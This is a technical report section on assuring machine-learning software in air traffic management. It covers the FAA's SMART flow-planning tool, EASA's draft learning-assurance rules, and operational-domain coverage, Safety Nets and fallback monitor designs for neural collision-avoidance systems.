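No plan can satisfy the condition for every possible storm, since a storm can close a sector. The planner can still prioritize advice that people can reverse. A flight held at the gate can leave early if the storm misses, but one that has flown 200 miles along a different route has few good ways to return to its original one. British trainees learn a similar rule, which they apply minutes ahead rather than hours.

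Forecasts made months ahead need even more caution. No weather forecast extends that far, so a six-month prediction can use only airline schedules and typical seasonal weather. It may help spot an overbooked holiday weekend, but it deserves less confidence than a forecast for the afternoon.

Testing can show much more here than it can for collisions, because overloaded sectors are common enough to count. If the standard were that at most one reroute in 1,000 may overload a sector, showing that SMART meets it would take about 3,000 reroutes without an overload. At the Washington pace, that would take more than two years, but the FAA could replay recorded days through SMART far faster and choose those with the worst storms. The replay would need a simulator to estimate how traffic would have moved after each recommendation, so the result would depend on the simulator's accuracy.

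Proof has a smaller role. Engineers could verify a conventional program that checks every recommendation against stated capacities before anyone sees it. That program would catch the 17th aircraft in B but not the storm, because the proof would depend on the forecast being correct.

### Missing data and switching it off

At least one of SMART's 200 data streams will often be missing. If each stream were available 99.9 per cent of the time and failed independently, all 200 would be present only $0.999^{200}$, or 82 per cent, of the time. SMART would have incomplete data for more than four hours a day. Streams that share a network also fail together.

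A missing data stream is easier to handle than one that has frozen. If the staffing data stops updating at noon, SMART may keep treating a sector as fully staffed after two people have gone home, and send it more traffic. The software therefore needs to track the age of each reading, allow a wider margin as readings get older, and stop recommending changes when a vital stream fails. The FAA could test this by replaying a recorded day with streams removed or frozen and checking which recommendations change.

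Switching SMART off should be much easier than switching off a learned controller that is separating traffic, because nobody has to take over 15 aircraft in less than a minute. Flights that have already departed keep their routes, human controllers keep working, and planners can delay departures while they return to their older methods.

Planning without SMART will become harder if the tool succeeds. The FAA wants SMART to get more out of existing airspace and make room for new airlines and other new users. Once airlines schedule flights to fill that room, planners working without SMART will face more traffic than they could have managed before it arrived. The staff who typed in British flight plans in 2023 also had more traffic than they could manage. Because SMART will be part of the command center's future backbone, one outage could also take away both its advice and the data people would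 need to plan without it. A provider could limit the problem by keeping the older tools running, having staff plan without SMART on some days, and setting traffic limits for an outage in advance.

### Whether human approval is enough

SMART may be able to tolerate more errors because a person reviews every recommendation, but the size of that benefit depends on how many bad ones reviewers catch. If each of the three groups independently caught 80 per cent, only 0.8 per cent would get through. If the second and third groups assumed that the first had checked, or saw only the same misleading forecast, the share could approach 20 per cent.

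Local managers know their own sectors, but a manager in A has good reason to accept a plan that sends A's excess traffic to B. The review therefore protects B only if a manager there is consulted too.

The October letter also raises the problem of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated recommendations. It cites a 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, which found the bias in experts as well as novices, and in teams as well as individuals. The review also found that training and instructions did not prevent it.

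In an earlier experiment, reported in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management* (2005), Ulla Metzger and Parasuraman gave experienced human controllers a program that helped them detect conflicts in simulated traffic. When the program was reliable, the controllers performed better and had less mental work. When it was inaccurate, they were worse at detecting a particular conflict with the program than without it. A person with an imperfect tool can therefore do worse than the person alone, so adding up their separate abilities overstates the protection.

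The experiment concerned conflicts minutes away, and SMART's reviewers usually have hours, so the effect may be smaller for them. But other features of the job could make it larger. If a facility receives ten recommendations a day and one in 500 is bad, its managers will see a bad one about every 50 days, after accepting hundreds of good ones. They will have to recognise it from data that SMART has already summarised. Maastricht's developers had a similar worry when they rejected a design in which people would mostly monitor a machine.

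The reviewers' miss rate is large enough to measure, unlike the chance that all the later layers miss a dangerous error. The FAA could insert deliberately bad recommendations into training exercises and count how many get through. If it inserted 60 and reviewers caught them all, the miss rate would probably be below 5 per cent. Records of real decisions would help too, and the October letter includes the question of whether the FAA logs which recommendations people accept or override. A high acceptance rate alone would prove little, since it could result from either good advice or inattentive reviewers.

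### How far the later layers help

The FAA can reply that a bad recommendation would not by itself cause a collision, even if everyone approved it. Human controllers still separate aircraft, and they can hold traffic outside a sector or refuse to accept more. Conflict alerts and the airborne collision avoidance system back them up.

This is a strong reply, and a simple calculation shows why. Let $\lambda_0$ be the accident rate in normally loaded sectors, $p$ the share of flight hours in overloaded ones, and $q$ the factor by which overload multiplies the rate. The average accident rate is

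$$\lambda = \lambda_0\,[\,1 + p\,(q-1)\,].$$

With invented values of $p = 0.005$ and $q = 10$, overload adds 4.5 per cent to the accident rate. If bad advice raised $p$ to 0.008, overload would add 7.2 per cent. If SMART prevented more overloads than it caused and cut $p$ to 0.003, overload would add 2.7 per cent. An imperfect planner could therefore make flying slightly safer, and withholding it until it was perfect would delay any such gain.

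The reply is weakest on $q$, because it depends on human controllers noticing conflicts, and a controller with too many aircraft has less time to notice each one. If $q$ were 100 instead of 10, the same rise in $p$ from 0.005 to 0.008 would increase the addition from about 50 per cent to 79 per cent. The FAA can measure $p$ from traffic records by comparing how often sectors exceed their capacity with and without SMART, on days with similar weather and demand.

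## Europe's proposed assurance rules for machine learning and the fallback designs that could meet them

The dispute over SMART is partly about what evidence a regulator should demand. No aviation authority appears to have finished writing rules for software that learns. The most detailed draft comes from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which prepares the EU's aviation safety rules. EASA would require evidence about the data, the training and the trained network. Where that evidence falls short, it expects developers to reduce the remaining risk by other means, such as a fallback, which is a simpler and separately checked system that takes over when a monitor flags the learned one as unreliable.

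### Why tracing requirements to code does not work

In conventional software assurance, engineers write down each requirement, break it into more detailed ones, and trace each of these to the lines of code that implement it and the tests that check it. They also measure whether the tests ran all the code, because code that isn't tied to a requirement may do something nobody wanted. NATS's design document contained a rule about duplicate waypoints, so such a check could have shown that FPRSA-R did not follow it.

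A neural network can also have requirements, such as never advising a climb towards an aircraft just above, but no line of its code implements that requirement. The code is a short loop that multiplies, adds and replaces negative values with zero. One test usually runs every line, so full code coverage provides almost no information about the network's behaviour. That behaviour depends on thousands of weights, none of which corresponds to any one requirement.

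EASA's concept paper *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications* (2024) keeps the traditional approach for the system as a whole but proposes "learning assurance" for the trained part. Developers would have to show that they had found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the network performs well enough on inputs that were not in its training data.

### What EASA has proposed and what it covers

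EASA published draft specifications, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025 and opened a three-month consultation. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply the specifications to each branch of aviation. In a paper for a September 2026 conference, EASA (2026) still described NPA 2025-07 as a proposal. As of early December, developers therefore appear to have a draft to work from but no binding rules.

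EASA intends to cover ground systems. Its list of affected regulations includes the one that governs European providers' safety cases and another on ground equipment. Waller's November 2025 slides, *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, give conflict resolution and flow management as example uses. The second proposal would contain the detailed requirements for providers.

Most of the learned controllers tested in simulation would fall outside NPA 2025-07. EASA sorts applications by who decides. At Level 1, the software helps a person, who makes and carries out every decision. At Level 2, the software may choose and carry out actions while a person oversees it and can override them. At Level 3, the software has full authority, with remote monitoring at most. NPA 2025-07 covers applications only up to Level 2 and only learning from data sets, so it excludes the policies trained by reinforcement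 learning in BlueSky.

In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a proposed new issue of the concept paper that adds reinforcement learning and Level 3, with comments due by 12 August. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) argues that reinforcement learning needs its own treatment because an established assurance method for supervised learning does not directly apply to it. In supervised learning, the training data is fixed and includes the right answers, but a reinforcement learning policy's own actions determine which situations it trains on.

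The safety limits are a further barrier. Ground software has assurance levels from 1, the strictest, to 4. In the 2024 concept paper, EASA said it would at first not accept machine learning at levels 1 or 2. Software that issued separation instructions without human review would probably need one of those levels. According to AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025), EASA wants to leave room for controlled experiments in lower-risk areas. That would suit a planning tool better than a learned controller that separates aircraft.

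### The industry standard, the FAA and the AI Act

EASA expects to rely partly on ED-324/ARP6983, a standard that the industry bodies EUROCAE in Europe and SAE in the United States are writing together. It would give developers an agreed process to follow. In August 2026, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues still called it "forthcoming" in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*.

The FAA published its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* in July 2024. It sets out principles, and the FAA has preferred to work out detailed requirements on individual projects. One principle is to distinguish software that finishes learning before entering service from software that continues to learn in use.

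The EU AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, sets requirements for high-risk AI, including for data, human oversight and robustness. These requirements do not apply directly to aviation, but Article 108 of the Act amends the EU's main aviation safety law so that future aviation rules must take them into account. EASA presents NPA 2025-07 as its response.

### From the operational design domain to a trained network

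Learning assurance starts with the operational design domain, for which EASA asks developers to specify the parameters, their ranges and the dependencies between them. EASA also warns of "novelties", conditions that fit every listed range but differ in some unlisted way. A military exercise that makes many pilots request unusual routes could be a novelty, since every position and speed might look normal. Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026) complain in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* that EASA gives developers no further guidance on defining this domain, and they propose a tabular format.

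The data must be representative, meaning that conditions appear about as often as they do in service, and complete, meaning that the data cover the whole domain. These aims conflict for rare situations. If storms and peak traffic coincide in one hour in a thousand, a representative set of 1,000 hours contains about one such hour. A developer may therefore need one data set to estimate average performance and another with a much larger share of rare cases.

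The developer must also look for plausible errors, such as a value recorded in the wrong units or the mislabelled descent instructions in Bluebird's records. The developer must keep the test data separate from the training data, and may need a new test set if it changes the network after seeing the test results.

EASA also requires evidence that training is repeatable. Replacing a few records, or starting from different random weights, should not produce a very different network. Otherwise, evidence about one version would be of little use after retraining.

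The next requirement is generalisation, or good performance on new data from the same distribution as the training data. EASA asks for a numerical bound, but the standard theoretical ones are weak. For a network selected from $|H|$ possible ones using $n$ independent examples, one textbook bound gives, with 95 per cent confidence,

$$\text{true error rate} \le \text{training error rate} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln |H| + \ln 20}{2n}}.$$

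An ACAS Xu network with 13,000 weights of 32 bits each is one of $2^{416{,}000}$ possible networks. With a million training examples, the last term is 0.38, so even a network with no training errors could be wrong up to 38 per cent of the time. But if the network makes no errors on a million separate, independent test cases, its error rate is below about three in a million by the $3/n$ rule, though only for traffic like the test cases.

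### Stability, robustness and the evidence EASA accepts

EASA defines robustness as a system's ability to "maintain its level of performance under all foreseeable conditions". For a system's trained component, this covers both generalisation and adverse conditions: rare combinations, inputs unlike the training data, and inputs chosen to cause mistakes.

Stability is a narrower property. If $f$ is the network's output, then for chosen tolerances $\delta$ and $\varepsilon$,

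$$\|x' - x\| < \delta \quad\Rightarrow\quad \|f(x') - f(x)\| < \varepsilon.$$

This resembles local robustness, but a network can satisfy it and still change its advice. Suppose the network scores a climb at 0.50 and a descent at 0.49, and the system picks the option with the higher score. Noise that moves each score by 0.01 can reverse the choice, even though both changes are within a tolerance of 0.02. A stable network can also be consistently wrong, so developers have to check its decisions against requirements too.

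EASA accepts tests as evidence for all these properties. It asks developers to evaluate performance over every pair of domain parameters, and stability over the whole domain. Covering every pair takes far fewer tests than covering every combination, since seven parameters with ten values each have 10 million combinations but only 2,100 pairs of values. But the British flight plan caused a failure only because six conditions held at once, and a test set can include every pair of those conditions without any single test combining all six.

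EASA also accepts mathematical evidence. In 2024 it called formal methods promising for robustness but limited to local evaluations, and suggested using them to find harmful inputs for retraining. EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA*, a study with Collins Aerospace, concluded that they can help assess stability, robustness and intended behaviour. Formal methods can now go beyond local evaluations for small networks. The verifiers in the 2026 competition settled every ACAS Xu case, and Julian and Kochenderfer have proved closed-loop safety for two aircraft. For a network that handles a busy sector, the methods are still limited to local evaluations.

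These objectives apply to the trained component, so meeting them would not rule out collisions like those Bak and Tran found over a sequence of decisions. A developer would also have to require closed-loop separation of the whole system, for which EASA relies on traditional assurance methods.

### From the training computer to years of service

After training, engineers convert the network to run on the operational computer, and may remove weights or store them with fewer digits to save space. EASA requires them to list each change, set a tolerance for differences in the output, and show that the network's important properties are preserved. It expects this to require special methods, such as formal methods. It also says that the use of graphics processors will require further guidance, partly because they do not always process operations in the same order. Szász and colleagues exploited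 this weakness.

Once a system is in service, the provider has to record data for safety monitoring and accident investigation. EASA's suggested questions for regulators include how a provider would detect falling performance, changes in the data and unexpected behaviour. A provider could compare predicted climb rates with actual ones every day. Unsafe instructions are harder to monitor this way because most do no visible harm.

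Approval would not automatically transfer from one control centre to another. In EASA's example, a developer moving a conflict-resolution tool to a new centre would have to collect data for the changed domain and repeat most of the verification. Guo and colleagues' results in unfamiliar sectors support this caution.

### Deriving the domain from recorded data

EASA's approach depends on a well-defined domain and on tests that cover it, and researchers at the German Aerospace Center published a study on each in 2026. Christensen and colleagues' method accepts conditions close enough to recorded ones. They tested it on HorizontalCAS, with 385,925 recorded states, and VerticalCAS, with 622,110.

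They used separate records to set the acceptance threshold so that the method would wrongly reject at most 10 per cent of new records. They then tested the method on a million states for each system, half from a range slightly wider than the permitted one and half from close to recorded states. More than 99 per cent of the states it accepted belonged to the domain. But it accepted only 59 per cent of the valid VCAS states and 46 per cent of the valid HCAS ones, because much of the domain never appeared in the recorded flights.

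The 10 per cent limit holds only when conditions occur as often as they did in the records. Even then, a monitor with this threshold could call the fallback in one in ten ordinary situations, far too often for a busy sector. Lowering the threshold as far as possible raised the acceptance rates only to 63 and 66 per cent, so the better remedy is to collect more varied data.

The method was good at excluding gaps in the data. In one test, the researchers left out all the records from one region of the VCAS domain. A convex boundary around the remaining data accepted 55 per cent of points in that region, while their method accepted 4 per cent. Marking the region's recorded points as forbidden reduced the method's figure to 0.6 per cent. The researchers note that the result shows where data is plentiful but does not establish which conditions are safe.

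### Measuring how much of the domain the tests cover

Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, divide each parameter into intervals and count how many combinations of intervals contain at least one test. For VerticalCAS they used 100 intervals for relative altitude, 32 for each aircraft's vertical rate, 60 for the time to closest approach and 9 for the previous advisory, which makes about 55 million combinations. Treating the intruder's vertical rate and the previous advisory as one interval each cut this to 192,000.

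They then removed combinations that they judged could not lead to a collision. If an aircraft can climb or descend at no more than 3,200 feet per minute and the intruder flies level, then with $\tau$ seconds left a near mid-air collision is possible only within a relative altitude of about

$$100 + 53.3\,\tau \text{ feet}.$$

At 10 seconds, this excludes intruders more than about 630 feet above or below. They also dropped encounters in which the aircraft were moving apart vertically, leaving 76,416 combinations. Nearly 2 million rows of data from earlier simulations covered 2,001 of them, or 2.6 per cent. Those simulations were not designed to cover the combinations. The method lists the missing ones, which engineers can use to create new tests.

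Some of the reduction is questionable. In VerticalCAS the previous advisory determines which of nine networks runs, so leaving it out counts a test of one network as coverage for all nine. Restoring that parameter would raise the total to about 688,000. Excluding aircraft that are moving apart also assumes that the system will not intervene, but a wrong advisory could turn one back towards the other.

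Stefani and colleagues stress that a combination counts as covered once somebody has tested it, even if the system behaves incorrectly in parts of it. As with grid-based proofs, the number of combinations grows too fast for the method to cover a busy sector.

### How a fallback design works

EASA accepts that developers may be unable to meet every learning objective in full, and asks them to reduce the remaining risk in other ways. A fallback design can do this with a monitor, a checked alternative to the learned controller, and a rule for switching between the two controllers. The monitor may check whether the traffic is inside the operational design domain, or whether a proposed instruction would keep aircraft apart.

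A good switching rule acts while the fallback can still succeed. Let $S_b$ be the set of traffic states from which the fallback can keep all aircraft apart for as long as it is in charge. Let $\Delta$ be the time until the next check plus the time needed to hand over. The system accepts the learned controller's instruction $a$ in state $x$ only if

$$\mathcal{R}^{a}_s(x) \cap U = \varnothing \ \text{ for } 0 \le s \le \Delta, \qquad \text{and} \qquad \mathcal{R}^{a}_\Delta(x) \subseteq S_b.$$

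The network's proposed instruction passes the test if no aircraft can lose separation before the fallback could take over, and the fallback could then keep them apart. If the next proposal fails, the aircraft follow the last accepted instruction during the handover, which the previous check has already shown to be safe. This argument holds however badly the network behaves, so the developer has to verify only the fallback, the monitor and the predictions they use.

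The time a handover takes has a large effect on how early the fallback must begin. Suppose two aircraft at the same level fly straight towards each other at 480 knots each, and the fallback turns one of them 30 degrees. Ignoring the time the turn takes, they pass 5 miles apart only if the turn begins when they are at least 19.3 miles apart. An automatic fallback with checks every 6 seconds has to step in at about 21 miles. If a person needs a minute to take over, the handover has to begin at about 37 miles. With a slower fallback, the monitor therefore has to reject instructions earlier, including some that might have turned out well.

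EASA's 2024 paper limits how much credit a developer can claim for such a design. In conventional systems, an independent check can justify a lower assurance level for the part it checks. EASA said that, for now, developers should not lower the assurance levels of parts inside a machine learning component. This appears to rule out using a monitor to justify a lower level for the network when both are in the same component.

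### Safety Nets: storing a network's mistakes

Christensen, Stefani and colleagues built their Safety Nets for HCAS and VCAS, whose neural networks reproduce a table of advisories. They ran the networks on every point of the table's grid and stored the correct advisory wherever a network gave a different one. In operation, the system rounds each situation to the nearest grid point and uses the stored advisory if there is one, or the network's if there isn't.

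| | HCAS (turns) | VCAS (climbs and descents) |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points checked | 2.2 million | 36.5 million |
| Points where the network was right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Exceptions stored, roughly | 7,500 | 810,000 |
| Memory for networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Memory for exceptions | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Training time | 77 hours | 269 hours |

The fallback was needed at 0.35 per cent of HCAS grid points and 2.23 per cent of VCAS ones. The share of flying time that needs it would depend on how often aircraft reach those points. A decision took less than 50 millionths of a second on a workstation, against a limit of one second.

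Christensen and colleagues compare the total memory of their systems, 4.76 MiB for HCAS and 223 MiB for VCAS, with the 4 GiB or more that a full ACAS X table would need. But their systems are much smaller than ACAS X and use only the best advisory at each grid point. A plain list of those advisories, at one byte each, would be just as correct without a network, and would take about 2 MiB for HCAS and 35 MiB for VCAS. The researchers estimate that a more compact format would reduce their VCAS system to 20 MiB. The method would be more useful at full scale, where they estimate about 1.2 billion states for each part of ACAS Xu, but only if the networks remain as accurate.

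The guarantee also applies only at the grid points, and aircraft fly between them too. HCAS rounds the intruder's bearing to the nearest multiple of 9 degrees, which can misplace an intruder 40,000 feet away by about 3,100 feet. Christensen and colleagues argue that their exhaustive check reduces the generalisation error to zero and so satisfies EASA's objective, but this is true only on the grid. An earlier design by Damour and colleagues (2021) used verifiers, including Reluplex, to check whole regions between grid points, but only for one pair of speeds and one value of the time remaining.

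A correct copy of the table can still be unsafe if the table itself is unsafe, and Jeannin and colleagues found unsafe choices in the table of an ACAS X prototype. HCAS here also gives both aircraft the same speed, and Julian and Kochenderfer could not prove their own networks safe in that case. Rounding the inputs does have an advantage, because Bak and Tran's backward search works on systems that do so. A developer could use this search to check a Safety Net in the closed loop.

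### When the monitor is wrong

A Safety Net's monitor cannot miss a mistake at any of the table's grid points because the developer has already found every mistake there. No such table exists for a busy sector, so a monitor there must assess new situations as they arise and will sometimes be wrong.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a learned controller makes 600 decisions an hour and one in 10,000 is dangerous. The monitor catches 99.9 per cent of these and wrongly rejects one safe decision in 1,000. A dangerous instruction would get through about once every two years of continuous operation. The monitor would also raise a false alarm about every 100 minutes, and ten out of every eleven alarms would be false. People who had to take over each time might begin to distrust it. Making the monitor less sensitive would reduce false alarms but let more dangerous instructions through.

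The calculation also assumes that the monitor is no more likely to fail when the learned controller does. If both use the same frozen radar track, both may classify a dangerous instruction as safe, much as the two copies of FPRSA-R failed on the same flight plan. The monitor could use positions reported by the aircraft as an independent source, though not for an aircraft whose transponder has failed.

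A monitor's task is simpler than that of the software it checks. It only has to predict whether one proposed instruction is safe, not find the best of a hundred, so engineers can write it as conventional code and verify it thoroughly. Using a second neural network as the monitor would lose much of this benefit. Christensen and colleagues left neural network monitors out of their study of operational domains because each would need its own assurance, and perhaps its own operational design domain.

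### When switching causes the conflict

Two control methods that are each safe alone can be dangerous in combination. Suppose the learned controller turns aircraft A left to pass behind aircraft B. Half a minute later, the monitor detects a fault in the data for a third aircraft and switches to a fallback that normally resolves such conflicts with a right turn. That turn sends A back towards B. Repeated switching could make A weave, as the vehicle did in de Priester and colleagues' simulation.

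The condition on $S_b$ prevents this if it accounts for turns and climbs already under way. The fallback must then plan from A's current left turn, not from its original heading. It should also stay in control until the conflict is over, so that a monitor that switches back and forth cannot keep reversing the plan. Safety Nets avoid the problem more simply because the network and the stored exceptions follow the same table.

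Many monitors may also switch to their fallbacks at the same time. A storm could take several neighbouring sectors outside their operational design domains within minutes, and each would need its fallback when its neighbours could not accept extra traffic. A provider should therefore test the fallback in several sectors simultaneously.

### Finding a safe default for a full sector

Fifteen aircraft in a sector cannot stop when the software fails. Sending each to a different flight level requires free levels and safe paths to reach them, and a storm or a neighbouring sector may block both.

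The fail-safe rule taught to British trainees is a partial answer, because it makes doing nothing safe at first. This gives the fallback time to take over, but new aircraft keep arriving. If the sector holds 15 aircraft and each stays for 15 minutes, one enters every minute on average. Neighbouring sectors would quickly have to stop sending traffic, or send only aircraft whose paths were already clear.

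The rule may also keep aircraft at lower levels or on longer routes than a less cautious plan would. A provider can reasonably accept this drawback, since human controllers already do.

If the fallback is a person, the sector can hold no more aircraft than that person can take over and handle. EASA warns that keeping a human in the loop is not enough. Within this traffic limit, a learned controller could still save fuel, reduce delays and relieve people of routine work.

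An automatic fallback might raise the limit, but it would have to control a full sector safely by itself. Such a program need not make the learned controller unnecessary, because the fallback only has to be safe, whereas the learned controller also has to be efficient. A rule-based program that sent aircraft on long detours could be a good fallback for twenty minutes but a poor way to run the sector all day. The fallback would still need assurance at the level required for separating aircraft, and neither the rule-based nor the search-based agent tested in Bluebird's 2025 exam achieved a satisfactory grade for safety.
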